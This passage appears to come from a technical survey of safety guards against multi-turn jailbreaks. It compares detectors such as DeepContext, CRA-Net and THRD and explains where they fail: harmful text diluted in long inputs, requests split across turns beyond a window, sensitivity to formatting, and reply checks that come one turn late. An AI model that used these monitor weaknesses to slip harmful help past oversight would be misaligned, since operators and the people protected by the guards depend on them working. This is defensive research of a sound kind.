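In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the filler and left only the harmful text, and recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful text is kept. They also measured the guard models' attention to the harmful text, meaning the weight it gets when the model computes its verdict. On the longest inputs, this weight was between a third and a fifth of its value on the shortest.

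Recall drops well before 32,000 words, a length few chats reach. With real WildChat conversations as filler, average recall across six guards fell from 69% at 250 words to 44% at 2,000 and 27% at 32,000. For comparison, conversations in the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built average 1,962 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

Dilution also affects other detectors, and their designers have reduced it by changing how the detector combines the text. Hu and colleagues trained a small model that encodes each message separately and then learns which messages to weigh most. It caught 92.1% of attacks while flagging 2.8% of harmless conversations. A version that used the same type of message encoder but averaged the messages caught 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that a new probe design was more accurate on long prompts than probes that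 average over the text.

Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation for Llama Guard 3's results, though. If it were, history should also have lowered performance on the human-written attacks, but it made no clear difference there. The harmful texts in *LongGuard* were also complete on their own. In a real multi-turn attack, some of the surrounding text is part of the evidence, so removing it loses evidence, and this experiment doesn't measure the effect of that loss.

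### Training and input format

A guard trained on single messages may not handle a transcript well. The best evidence for this comes from a detector that did better with history. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a text encoder to place harmful and harmless inputs far apart. Their detector classifies a new input by whether it is closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. They then replayed attacks that encode their wording and spread the instructions over several messages.

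The detector classified more conversations correctly when it received all the user's messages so far than when it received only the current one, the reverse of the Llama Guard 3 result. There are two likely reasons. No single message in these attacks contains the whole instruction, so the detector needs the history. Qiu and Li also chose the detector's threshold on complete prompts, and the accumulated messages resemble a complete prompt much more than a single message does.

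The format of a conversation affects how many attacks a guard detects. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned three guards of about 8 billion parameters on 779 long conversations. One version of each guard was trained on full transcripts, and others were trained on the user's messages alone, rewritten as a list. On a separate benchmark of attacks, Qwen3Guard's recall was 54.9% with full transcripts and 93.8% with a bulleted list. Llama Guard 3's recall was lower with the list, at 24.1% compared with 75.1% for full transcripts.

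Qwen3Guard's recall was 93.8% when the history was formatted as a bulleted list, but only 33.6% when it was numbered. Both lists contain the same messages, so dilution can't account for the 60-point gap. The higher figure doesn't establish that bulleted lists are better, because only recall was reported and a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. The gap does suggest that an operator who changes how the software lays out the history should test the guard again.

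Leaving out the replies can also make the history useless. Sheta and Masoudi gave Llama Guard 3 8B only the user's messages, either three at a time or all together. On human-written attacks its AUC was 0.45 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. On successful Crescendo attacks it was 0.15 and 0.19, so the guard usually rated them safer than ordinary chats. They point out that Llama Guard is designed to label prompts and replies by category of harm, and the user's side of a gradual attack may contain nothing that fits a category.

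### Model size and the judge's instructions

A guard's size is a poor predictor of how badly long inputs affect it, although the guard that history hurt most in the Conf-Guard benchmark has only 1 billion parameters. In *LongGuard*, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard kept almost all its recall as inputs grew from 250 to 1,000 words (92% to 89%), while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 fell from 56% to 25%. The largest guard, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, held up best over the full range, losing only 15 points. Guards of the same size also differ widely. At 32,000 words, PolyGuard still caught 50% of the harmful texts, while WildGuard, also with 7 billion parameters, caught almost none.

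Stronger general models make better judges. Hu and colleagues compared three Claude models with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on their 14,038 conversations.

| Judge | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, two of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% | 0.61 |
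| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |
| Small model trained on dialogues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

Claude Opus 4.7 caught twice as many attacks as the windowed Llama model, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger still. However, Hu and colleagues didn't test the Claude models with a shorter window, so the improvement could come from better judgement of text of any length. The small model's training data covered attack strategies similar to those in the test and drew harmless chats from some of the same collections, so its lead over Opus 4.7 might shrink on an operator's own traffic.

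The judge's instructions are another possible cause. The GPT-4.1 prompt in the Conf-Guard benchmark lists harm categories, and the GPT-5 nano prompt in *DeepContext* lists warning signs such as attempts to override instructions. Neither includes an instruction to check whether the conversation is escalating. A judge that follows such a prompt closely could read the whole refund conversation and pass it, because no single message shows any of the listed signs.

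The Llama 3.3 70B rows come closest to a test. Given the whole conversation, the model checked the user's real goal, possible harm and known tactics, including gradual escalation. When two of the three checks had to agree, it caught about as many attacks as the version that read four turns, with about the same rate of false alarms. So for this model, adding both the history and a question about escalation made almost no difference. A stronger model might make better use of the question, but none of these experiments changed the instructions while keeping the judge and the history the same.

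Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that guards ignore the order of turns and the relations between them even when they have the full history. Their system therefore converts each turn into answers to 15 fixed questions, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal, whether that goal is still active and whether the reply gives substantive help. It then checks ten rules that combine these answers within a turn or across neighbouring turns, instead of asking for one overall verdict. In the refund case, a rule could test whether the customer has been seeking an exception and the bot is now granting it.

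Every rule requires evidence from the target model's replies, so a suspicious request alone never triggers an alarm. Li and colleagues report that the rules detected more attacks than open guard models did on the same inputs. If so, the history contained useful evidence that those guards did not use.

### Attacks longer than the window

Albrethsen and colleagues point out that an attack can last longer than a short window. Suppose the customer who splits a $120 claim into three $40 refunds spends ten turns on other questions between claims. A five-turn window never contains two of the claims, so even a perfect judge would see only one small refund at a time.

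The recorded benchmarks rarely test this. Half the attacks in *DeepContext* have seven turns or fewer, at most two more than the window. Splitting is also uncommon in the available data. Of the 48,339 attack conversations that Hu and colleagues collected for training, only 2,095 divide a harmful goal into separate questions. Another 903 have a single malicious message late in an otherwise harmless conversation, which is easier to judge from the latest turn alone than from the whole history. Short windows can do better on average across mostly gradual attacks, but that doesn't show they are safe against splitting.

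An operator can check both the whole text and its parts. Chen and colleagues first run the guard on the whole text. If it finds nothing, they split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if the guard judges any chunk harmful. On inputs padded with real chats, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.47 to 0.71. Guards that already handled long inputs well gained almost nothing, and the extra calls take more compute.

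For conversations, the equivalent is to run the same judge on the latest turns and on the full history, and to halt if either score crosses its own threshold. But two checks that each halt 5% of harmless conversations could together halt up to 10%, so an operator with a limit of 5% has to make both checks more lenient.

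## Recorded conversations: small models that keep a running memory

A stateful guard reads only the new message and its own compact record of the conversation, rather than a short window of turns or the whole transcript. The work per turn therefore stays the same however long the conversation gets, and an early suspicious turn can still affect the score long after a five-turn window would have dropped it.

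Albrethsen and colleagues' detector, DeepContext, keeps a list of numbers that a neural network learns to update. Mishra and colleagues track three quantities that a person can interpret. Hu and colleagues keep a summary of each message, and Kim keeps the user's messages but drops the replies. These last two records grow with the conversation, so they aren't strictly running memories, but they also let the judge skip most of the text.

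### How DeepContext updates its memory

DeepContext first converts each new message into a vector, e(t). A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, produces one vector per token, and DeepContext averages these vectors with learned weights so that words typical of attacks count for more.

The memory is another list of numbers, h(t), with 2,048 entries in each of three layers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of neural network, calculates it from the new message and the previous memory:

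| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Update gate | z(t) = σ(W₁e(t) + U₁h(t − 1) + b₁) |
| Reset gate | r(t) = σ(W₂e(t) + U₂h(t − 1) + b₂) |
| Candidate memory | c(t) = tanh(W₃e(t) + U₃(r(t) ⊙ h(t − 1)) + b₃) |
| New memory | h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t − 1) + z(t) ⊙ c(t) |

Training sets the weights W, U and b. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

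The reset gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new message. The update gate controls how much of the candidate replaces the old memory. If a memory entry is 0.6 and its candidate is 0.9, an update gate of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, while a gate of 0.9 gives 0.87. Both gates depend on the old memory as well as the new message, so the same words can change the memory a lot in one conversation and hardly at all in another. For example, "Go ahead with that" could raise the risk after a draft approval note but not after a question about opening hours.

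A classifier then takes the new memory and the current message's vector and returns the probability of an attack. Albrethsen and colleagues give it the message directly as well as through the memory because the memory can weaken a strong signal. This way, a blatant request can trigger an alarm by itself.

The equations cover only the user's messages, but the published example transcripts also have a score for each reply. In one transcript from a human red-teaming event, the score jumps from 0.07 to 0.44 on a reply about who has authority over the model. DeepContext then blocks the user's next question, which scores 0.54. If the deployed version reads replies, they can contribute substantially to the score.

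### Results on 1,010 conversations

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They compared it with nine other detectors on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The table shows the best of the nine and two instructive weaker ones. The general-purpose guard models read a five-turn window.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average turn of detection |
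|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepContext | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 5.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 8.00 |

These figures imply that DeepContext caught about 174 attacks and wrongly flagged about 28 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Granite Guardian caught about 120 and wrongly flagged about 25. Their false alarm counts are similar, so a looser threshold doesn't explain DeepContext's higher recall on this benchmark. Precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are far rarer than the benchmark's one conversation in five.

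The detection times are harder to interpret. Qwen3Guard has the fastest time, but it caught only 36% of attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues think these were mostly the obvious ones. They also don't report when each attack first produced a harmful reply. An alarm at turn 4 is in time for an attack that succeeds at turn 7 but not for one that succeeds at turn 3, so operators can't tell from DeepContext's average of 4.24 turns how many attacks it would have stopped in time.

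### What else could explain DeepContext's lead

Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, which develops DeepContext, and much of the training data is proprietary. Three datasets supplied both training and test conversations, with no conversation used for both. These datasets account for 70 of the 210 test attacks and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations. A detector that has learned a dataset's style has an advantage on new samples from it, which the other guards may not have had.

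The paper includes no test of DeepContext without its memory. This is a serious gap, because the training alone could account for much of the lead. DeepContext also did best on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts, with an F1 of 0.98 compared with 0.88 for Qwen3Guard. Single prompts have no earlier turns to remember, so DeepContext's advantage on them came from something other than tracking a conversation.

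Conversation length is another possible explanation. The attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so a guard that checks every turn has more chances to raise an alarm during an attack. A guard that flagged 10% of turns at random would flag 52% of seven-turn conversations and 34% of four-turn ones. The other guards in the comparison presumably had the same extra chances, so this would inflate every guard's recall more than it would inflate DeepContext's lead. But a GRU can also learn to count turns and raise its score as the conversation goes on, which a guard with a five-turn window can't do past the fifth turn.

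Conversation length can account for most of a result. *PsychoPass* tried to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks had succeeded from the path each conversation took through a vector space. The AUC was 0.991, mostly because failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the turn count from the inputs made no difference, because the total length of the path carried the same information. On conversations cut to six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The paper estimates that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal.

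That experiment separated successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from harmless conversations, so the 95% doesn't apply to DeepContext. A fair test would compare attacks with harmless conversations of the same length, and Albrethsen and colleagues didn't run one. They report false alarms on harmless conversations in which the model makes complex function calls to operate other software. They suspect DeepContext sometimes mistakes technical instructions for malicious code, which would be a problem for coding assistants.

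### Tracking three measurable trends

Mishra and colleagues' framework, Conversational Risk Accumulation, replaces the learned memory with three signals that an operator can inspect.

The first signal is topic drift. The software converts the purpose the user stated at the start and a summary of the conversation so far into two vectors, then calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

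Another signal measures how much sensitive information the target model has disclosed about each entity (a person, organisation or place). Each type of entity has a list of attributes, such as a person's employer, location and schedule. Each disclosed attribute adds to the entity's weight, from 0.05 if it is public to 0.35 if it is restricted. The software multiplies this weight by the square of the share of attributes disclosed, adds up the results for all entities and divides the total by the maximum possible weight. Squaring makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts. For an entity with six attributes, the squared share is 1/9 when two are disclosed and 1 when all six are.

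The third signal is the compliance trend, which rises when the target model's refusals become less frequent. The software identifies refusals with a list of keywords, fits a straight line to them over a six-turn window, and reverses the sign of the line's slope.

The overall score is a weighted sum, after rescaling drift and the compliance trend to the range from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance trend.

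The refund attack would barely move any of these signals. The customer talks about refunds throughout, and the bot discloses nothing sensitive and never refuses, so there is no decline in refusals to detect. The compliance trend is also slow. By the paper's calculation, it takes at least a full window to respond after refusals start to decline, but half of the successful Crescendo attacks that Sheta and Masoudi recorded took three user messages or fewer.

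### How well the three signals work

Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 conversations, each with eight user turns. Each attack has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, so neither length nor subject is enough to tell them apart. The attacks split a forbidden request across turns, wear down refusals, or piece together a profile of someone. For a second version, GPT-4o mini, an older small model, reworded the templates used to write the conversations.

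Besides the weighted sum, they tested CRA-Net, a small GRU that takes eight numbers per turn, including the three signals and simpler measurements such as reply length. They also trained one version of CRA-Net to keep information about the attack type out of its memory. During training, a second network learned to predict the type from that memory, while CRA-Net learned to make those predictions fail.

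| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, reworded | Harmless chats flagged at 90% recall, reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.83 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net, hiding attack type | 0.92 | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Overall, the weighted sum is close to guessing. It works well on two of the three types of attack, but on profiling attacks it usually scores harmless conversations as riskier than attacks, with an AUC of 0.16 on the original benchmark. This is because the harmless conversations ask about famous historical figures, and the replies are full of names and places that the software counts as disclosures. Drift has a similar weakness on real chats because honest users also change the subject.

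This had not shown up in tests on CoSafe, where every gradual attack has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so counting turns separates the two perfectly. The weighted sum scored an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, but only 0.08 when Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT.

CRA-Net's near-perfect result depended partly on the wording of the templates. Before the rewording, it flagged only 0.8% of harmless conversations at the threshold chosen for 90% recall. The version that hides the attack type did better after the rewording, but it still flagged 17.5% of harmless conversations, which is far too many for a live product.

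New types of attack are a bigger problem. Mishra and colleagues added two more types to the benchmark, then trained CRA-Net on four of the five types at a time and tested it on the fifth. The AUC was 1.00 for attacks that wear down refusals, but 0.42 for profiling and 0.34 for splitting, both worse than guessing. They therefore don't recommend CRA-Net as a general guard against unfamiliar attacks.

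CRA-Net did better than this might suggest at separating 750 attacks, which the paper describes as human-written, from 222 harmless ShareGPT chats of the same length. Its AUC was 0.92. Given the whole transcript, Llama Guard 3 1B reached 0.70 and the smallest Qwen3Guard model reached 0.997. With its threshold from the synthetic benchmark, however, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the attacks while flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats. An operator would have had to recalibrate it to benefit from how well it ranked the conversations.

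Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on real harmless chats instead. They report that the version hiding the attack type then catches every attack in their synthetic test while flagging at most 1% of ShareGPT chats. This result needs checking because the paper gives a recall of 90% at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, but raising a threshold can't increase recall on the same test set. The paper also reports that the detector flags every ShareGPT chat at the lower threshold and none at the higher one. The thresholds differ by only 0.016, so a small change in the scores could make the guard unusable.

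### Keeping a summary of every message

Hu and colleagues' detector encodes each message separately instead of compressing the conversation into a single state. A small language model produces one summary vector for each message and one vector for each of its tokens. A second network then compares the summaries and can refer back to the tokens of any message. It could detect from the summaries that the customer keeps returning to exceptions, and then check the exact words of the draft note.

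This takes much less computation than encoding the full transcript. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, encoding each message separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer, against 37.7 million for the full transcript. The second network adds 625 comparisons among 25 summaries (one for each message and one for the whole conversation) and about 154,000 between summaries and tokens. An operator could also store the vectors and encode only the new message at each turn.

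Hu and colleagues tested what each part contributes, which Albrethsen and colleagues did not do for DeepContext's memory. All versions used the same type of message encoder and the same 98,626 training conversations.

| How the detector combines messages | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compares summaries and looks back at tokens | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
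| Looks back at tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the extra attacks caught, and looking back at the exact words nearly halves the false alarms. Because the encoder and training data stay the same, these results are better evidence than DeepContext's that relations between turns help a detector. The drop in false alarms also suggests that a guard with only summaries would interrupt more honest users.

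The test set includes harmless conversations that resemble attacks, among them 278 long ones meant to stop the detector from relying on length, but the paper gives no separate results for these. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, generated more than half of the test attacks themselves (3,211 of 5,856). They removed test conversations that shared openings, endings or certain messages with the training set, but attacks from similar generators may still resemble each other in ways that real attacks wouldn't.

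The detector judged each conversation once, with only a final reply from the target model removed. The 92.1% therefore doesn't measure how early it would have raised an alarm. An operator who wants to halt conversations would have to run it after every message and measure false alarms again, since each harmless conversation would then be scored many times and could cross the threshold at any point.

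### Keeping only the user's messages

Kim's method, Defensive M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), shortens the transcript by a fixed rule. It deletes the target model's replies and joins the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or text that looks like computer code. Kim then fine-tunes an existing guard model on conversations in one of these formats. For Qwen3Guard, the bulleted format cut the average input by 94.6%, from 3,231 tokens to 173.

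The effect on recall depended on the guard. The table gives the results on the main benchmark, SafeDialBench, which has 2,037 attacks.

| Guard | Full transcript | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

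Eight of the nine compressed versions caught fewer attacks than the same guard with full transcripts. The exception, which is the paper's headline result, came from a different set of random seeds than the other results. The choice of seed made a large difference for some guards. Nemotron's recall with the bulleted list, for example, ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% over three training runs. Training Qwen3Guard on all three formats together didn't make it more robust, and its recall with the bulleted list dropped to 31.4%.

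On a smaller test that included harmless conversations, Llama Guard did well with every format. With either kind of list, it caught 98% of the 102 attacks and flagged one of the 93 harmless conversations, so deleting the replies doesn't always remove the evidence. The guard seems to have learned to recognise some attacks in the short format, but this didn't extend to the wider range of attacks in SafeDialBench.

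Kim also reports a 93-fold reduction in training tokens, from 15.7 million to 169,000. Much of this comes from how the two methods prepare their data. The full-transcript version first has a model generate every reply, which takes 7.3 million tokens, and then trains on the conversation as it stood after each turn. The compressed version trains on each complete conversation only once. If U is the average length of a user message and R that of a reply, the training text for n turns is

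n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R) for full transcripts, and about nU for the compressed version.

For a ten-turn conversation with messages and replies of 100 tokens each, the full-transcript version trains on 11,000 tokens and the compressed version on 1,000. The full-transcript version would need only 2,000 if it also trained on each conversation once, instead of on every prefix. Training on prefixes is useful, though, because a live guard has to judge unfinished conversations. An operator who trained the compressed version on them as well would lose part of the reduction in training tokens. The reduction at run time doesn't depend on whether training uses prefixes.

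### What a compact state can lose

Each of these records leaves out something a judge might need. Kim names the missing replies as a limitation, since they may show the target model beginning to comply. In the refund case, the list would still contain the request for an approval note, but it wouldn't show the guard whether the bot had written one or refused.

A fixed-size memory can also lose exact details. To catch the customer who splits a $120 claim into three refunds, a guard has to remember the amounts and that they belong to the same order. DeepContext is trained to separate attacks from harmless chats, and few of the multi-turn attacks in its training data may require adding up numbers, so it may not learn to retain them. Mishra and colleagues' disclosure signal tracks personal and organisational information, so it would also miss the total unless the operator added refunds to its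 list.

Old information can fade from a GRU. If the update gate for an entry is 0.2 at every turn, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the old value is left after ten turns. At 0.01, about 90% is left. Training can teach the gates to stay nearly closed during small talk, but only if the training data includes attacks with long harmless stretches. Mishra and colleagues also have to choose what to keep when a conversation mentions too many entities to store. They suggest dropping the less sensitive ones and giving old disclosures less weight. They warn that a short window could miss an entity that appears at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

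Some messages become suspicious only in hindsight. The customer's question about whether supervisors make exceptions for late parcels seems harmless when it arrives, so the guard may not store its exact wording. When the customer later asks for an approval note, a judge with the transcript can reread the earlier question, but a GRU has only what it stored at the time. Hu and colleagues' detector can reread the original tokens, but only the first 256 of each message and only in the 24 most recent messages.

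A running memory can retain evidence that the transcript lacks. In the attacks recorded for *PsychoPass*, the attacker could discard an exchange after a refusal and try again, and the final transcript omitted the discarded exchange. A stateful guard could still count that refusal if the operator keeps the guard's memory when a user edits or deletes a message.

A person can't tell from 2,048 numbers why the guard ended a conversation. Mishra and colleagues propose giving reviewers a short report on which signals rose and which parts of the conversation contributed. With DeepContext, a reviewer would need the transcript, so an operator who wants to handle complaints or retrain the guard has to keep the text anyway.

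## Live automated attacks: a prompted judge with a running risk score

A live automated attacker, unlike a recorded one, can choose each message based on the target model's last reply, so it can try something else after a refusal. *D-Judge* (2026) attributes part of the success of multi-turn attacks to this feedback.

THRD, a defence published in June 2026, cut the success rate of attackers of this kind from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. It needs no training, because its judges are an existing language model following written instructions. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models from 2024 that are far behind those of late 2026. The developers measured false alarms only on single prompts, so it is unclear how often THRD would shut out an honest user in the middle of a conversation.

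### How THRD scores a turn

THRD makes three judgements at each turn. A turn-level assessor rates the risk of the current message (R) from 1 to 5. A history analyser reads the whole dialogue and judges whether the user is escalating towards something forbidden (h). A response evaluator checks whether the target model's last reply helped the attacker (r).

A formula combines the history and reply signals, with weights α and β:

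Ω = √(αh² + βr²).

An attenuation term controls how much this counts:

Λ = 1 − (R − 1)/(5 − 1).

Λ is 1 when the current message gets a rating of 1, 0.5 when it gets a 3, and 0 when it gets a 5. The rest of the conversation therefore counts most when the current message looks harmless, which is when a filter that reads single messages fails. THRD also adds a penalty when the risk rises from turn to turn.

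THRD has two score thresholds, 2.0 and 3.5. After a high-risk score, it refuses the message and everything after it in that conversation. Scores between the thresholds apparently don't usually lead to a refusal. At the first turn, 86% of attacks scored between 2.0 and 4.0, but THRD refused only 18% to 29% of attacks at that point.

A simplified score, R + Λ × Ω, shows how the parts interact. It leaves out the penalty for rising risk. The signals and weights are invented, with h and r running from 0 to 4 and α and β both set to 0.5. The conversation is a shorter version of the refund attack.

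| Turn | Customer's message | R | h | r | Λ × Ω | Score |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Asks whether supervisors make exceptions for late parcels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Asks for a draft of the approval note | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | "Great, go ahead with that" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The third message gets the lowest possible rating on its own, but the rest of the conversation raises the score well above 3.5. Without the history signal, the score would be 3.1 and the payout would go through. The second turn's score falls between the thresholds, and a penalty for the rise since the first turn could push it above the upper threshold.

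### Results against two attack programs

The developers tested THRD against X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan, revise and check an attack, and Tempest, which explores many possible continuations of a conversation. They then removed parts of THRD to see what each contributed. These are the results for X-Teaming against Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| No defence | 86.7% |
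| Without history analyser and response evaluator | 33.30% |
| Without history analyser | 26.07% |
| Without turn-level assessor | 25.37% |
| Without response evaluator | 17.07% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Complete THRD | 1.59% |

Rating each message separately prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so many of X-Teaming's messages must have looked suspicious out of context. But a third of attacks still succeeded, and THRD needed the other two judgements to stop nearly all of them.

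Conversation history clearly helped THRD, whereas it made some other guards worse. This may be because THRD evaluates history separately. The assessor rates the current message alone, so earlier harmless text can't lower its rating of a blatant request.

The table probably overstates what each part contributes, though. Removing a signal usually lowers the risk score, so if the thresholds stay the same, THRD raises fewer alarms, both correct and false. The developers report no false refusal rates for the reduced versions. A fairer comparison would reset the thresholds so that every version flagged the same share of harmless conversations.

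The exact formula matters much less than the judgements that go into it. In a separate test with Tempest and 100 forbidden instructions, the developers tried seven versions of the formula, and all of them kept attack success below 2%. Even a version with the attenuation term reversed, so that history counts most when the current message already looks dangerous, let through 0.69% of attacks on Qwen and 1.93% on Llama, compared with 0.57% and 0.85% for the chosen version. The developers preferred the chosen version because it worked about equally well on both models, while most alternatives did worse on Llama.

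These rates must count more than one attempt per instruction, because 0.57% of 100 instructions isn't a whole number. An attacker needs only one success, so the share of instructions for which Tempest eventually got an answer could be higher.

### Does the order of turns matter?

THRD first refused most X-Teaming attacks at the second turn.

| First refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
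| Turn 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| Turn 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Turn 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

The developers conclude that a defence has to combine evidence across turns, since more than 70% of attacks got past the first turn. The timing alone doesn't show this, because a filter that reads one message at a time would also have caught an attack at turn 2 if the second message was openly harmful. The version of THRD without the history analyser is better evidence, because removing only that analyser's information made THRD miss many more attacks.

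To test whether order matters, the developers shuffled the earlier turns before giving them to the history analyser. Attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. An increase is expected if order carries information, but these increases were about half a percentage point, and some changes to the formula had a larger effect. The analyser must therefore rely mostly on the content of the earlier turns. In the refund attack, a judge can probably identify what is happening from the questions about exceptions and the draft note, whatever their order.

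On recorded conversations, Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from relations between turns. They kept each turn's answers to their 15 questions unchanged and added the rules that link neighbouring turns. This caught another 172 harmful conversations in the English part of SafeDialBench, with 14 more false alarms. Recall rose by about 9 percentage points, partly because their within-turn rules have less access to history than THRD's analyser does.

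### The cost of permanent refusal

After one high-risk alarm, THRD refuses for the rest of the conversation. This stops an attacker from rewording the rejected request and removes the informative replies that a live attacker learns from. Without this rule, attack success on X-Teaming was 5.15% instead of 1.59%, so some attackers succeeded after a refusal.

An honest user can't recover either. Suppose a conversation has twenty harmless turns, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly raising a high-risk alarm on each. The user loses 0.2 turns on average if each alarm blocks only one message, but about 2 if the first alarm also blocks everything after it. The share of harmless turns refused rises from 1% to about 10%, although the judge is no less accurate.

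The developers' tests can't measure this harm, because a single prompt has no later turns to lose. Even on single prompts, false alarms were the harder problem. At a threshold of 1.0, THRD flagged nearly all harmless queries. At 2.0 it still flagged some, but the developers report only that the share was below 20%. The upper threshold of 3.5 must flag fewer, since any query that scores above it also scores above 2.0. THRD lowered the target models' results on MMLU and GSM8K, which test general knowledge and school mathematics, by at most 1.5%. But such questions rarely look dangerous, so these results are little guide to how THRD treats a nurse who asks several questions about overdoses.

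The early refusals are also a concern. THRD refused 18% to 29% of attacks based on the first message, which attackers design to look harmless. Some of these messages may have revealed the attack, but others may have been questions that honest users also ask. If so, a permanent refusal at turn 1 would prevent those users from having a conversation.

Testing this requires harmless multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a dataset that matches attacks with such conversations. Running THRD on this dataset would show how many honest users the permanent refusal affects and how early it happens.

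THRD's developers acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose products and suggest making refusals reversible. For example, an operator could refuse only the current message after the first alarm and end the conversation after the second. On the X-Teaming test, this would weaken security by at most the difference of 3.56 percentage points, as long as the attackers behave the same way.

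Permanent refusal also covers only one conversation. An attacker who can open a new chat loses only the earlier replies. Extending the refusal to the whole account would prevent this, but it would make every false alarm far more harmful.

### A reply check that comes one turn late

The response evaluator reads the target model's last reply, and its verdict enters the score at the next turn. In the invented refund conversation, THRD therefore counts the draft approval note against the customer only after the customer has it. This still helps if the note is a step towards the payout, but it is too late if the note is itself the forbidden content.

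The developers' success count can hide such cases. In their threshold analysis, they count an attack as successful if its score at the final turn is below the threshold, so an attack that obtained the forbidden content at turn 3 and raised an alarm at turn 4 would count as stopped.

Holding the reply back until the check finishes avoids this problem. Li and colleagues' system keeps each candidate reply in a private buffer and releases it only if it completes none of the forbidden patterns. Shen and colleagues define the monitor's target more precisely, as the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would, together with everything already delivered, give the user enough to cause harm. This definition suits attacks that split a goal into parts, because the monitor should withhold the last harmless-looking part. Under the same definition, it should leave earlier, exploratory questions alone.

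*Cognitive Firewall* gives an idea of how much it helps to check each reply before the user sees it. Its defence uses a small model, Qwen3 8B, as a judge that answers four questions. Before the target model replies, the judge checks the purpose of the request, any claim to special authority, and whether the conversation is escalating. It then checks the candidate reply. The defence blocks the turn if any of the four checks raises an alarm.

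| Attack set | No defence | All four checks | Without escalation check | Without reply check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crescendo | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| ActorAttack | 30% | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| Human-written | 74% | 14% | 16% | 32% |

Removing the reply check weakened the defense far more than removing the escalation check. The escalation check stopped many attacks earlier, but without it, the reply check usually caught them in time. Each set has only 50 conversations, so a difference of 2 percentage points is a single attack. The attackers also followed recorded scripts, although the target model wrote new replies. The larger differences still suggest that THRD would benefit from running its response evaluator before the user sees the reply. But the three calls already take 15 to 22 seconds per turn, and the user would have to wait for the evaluator after the reply is complete.

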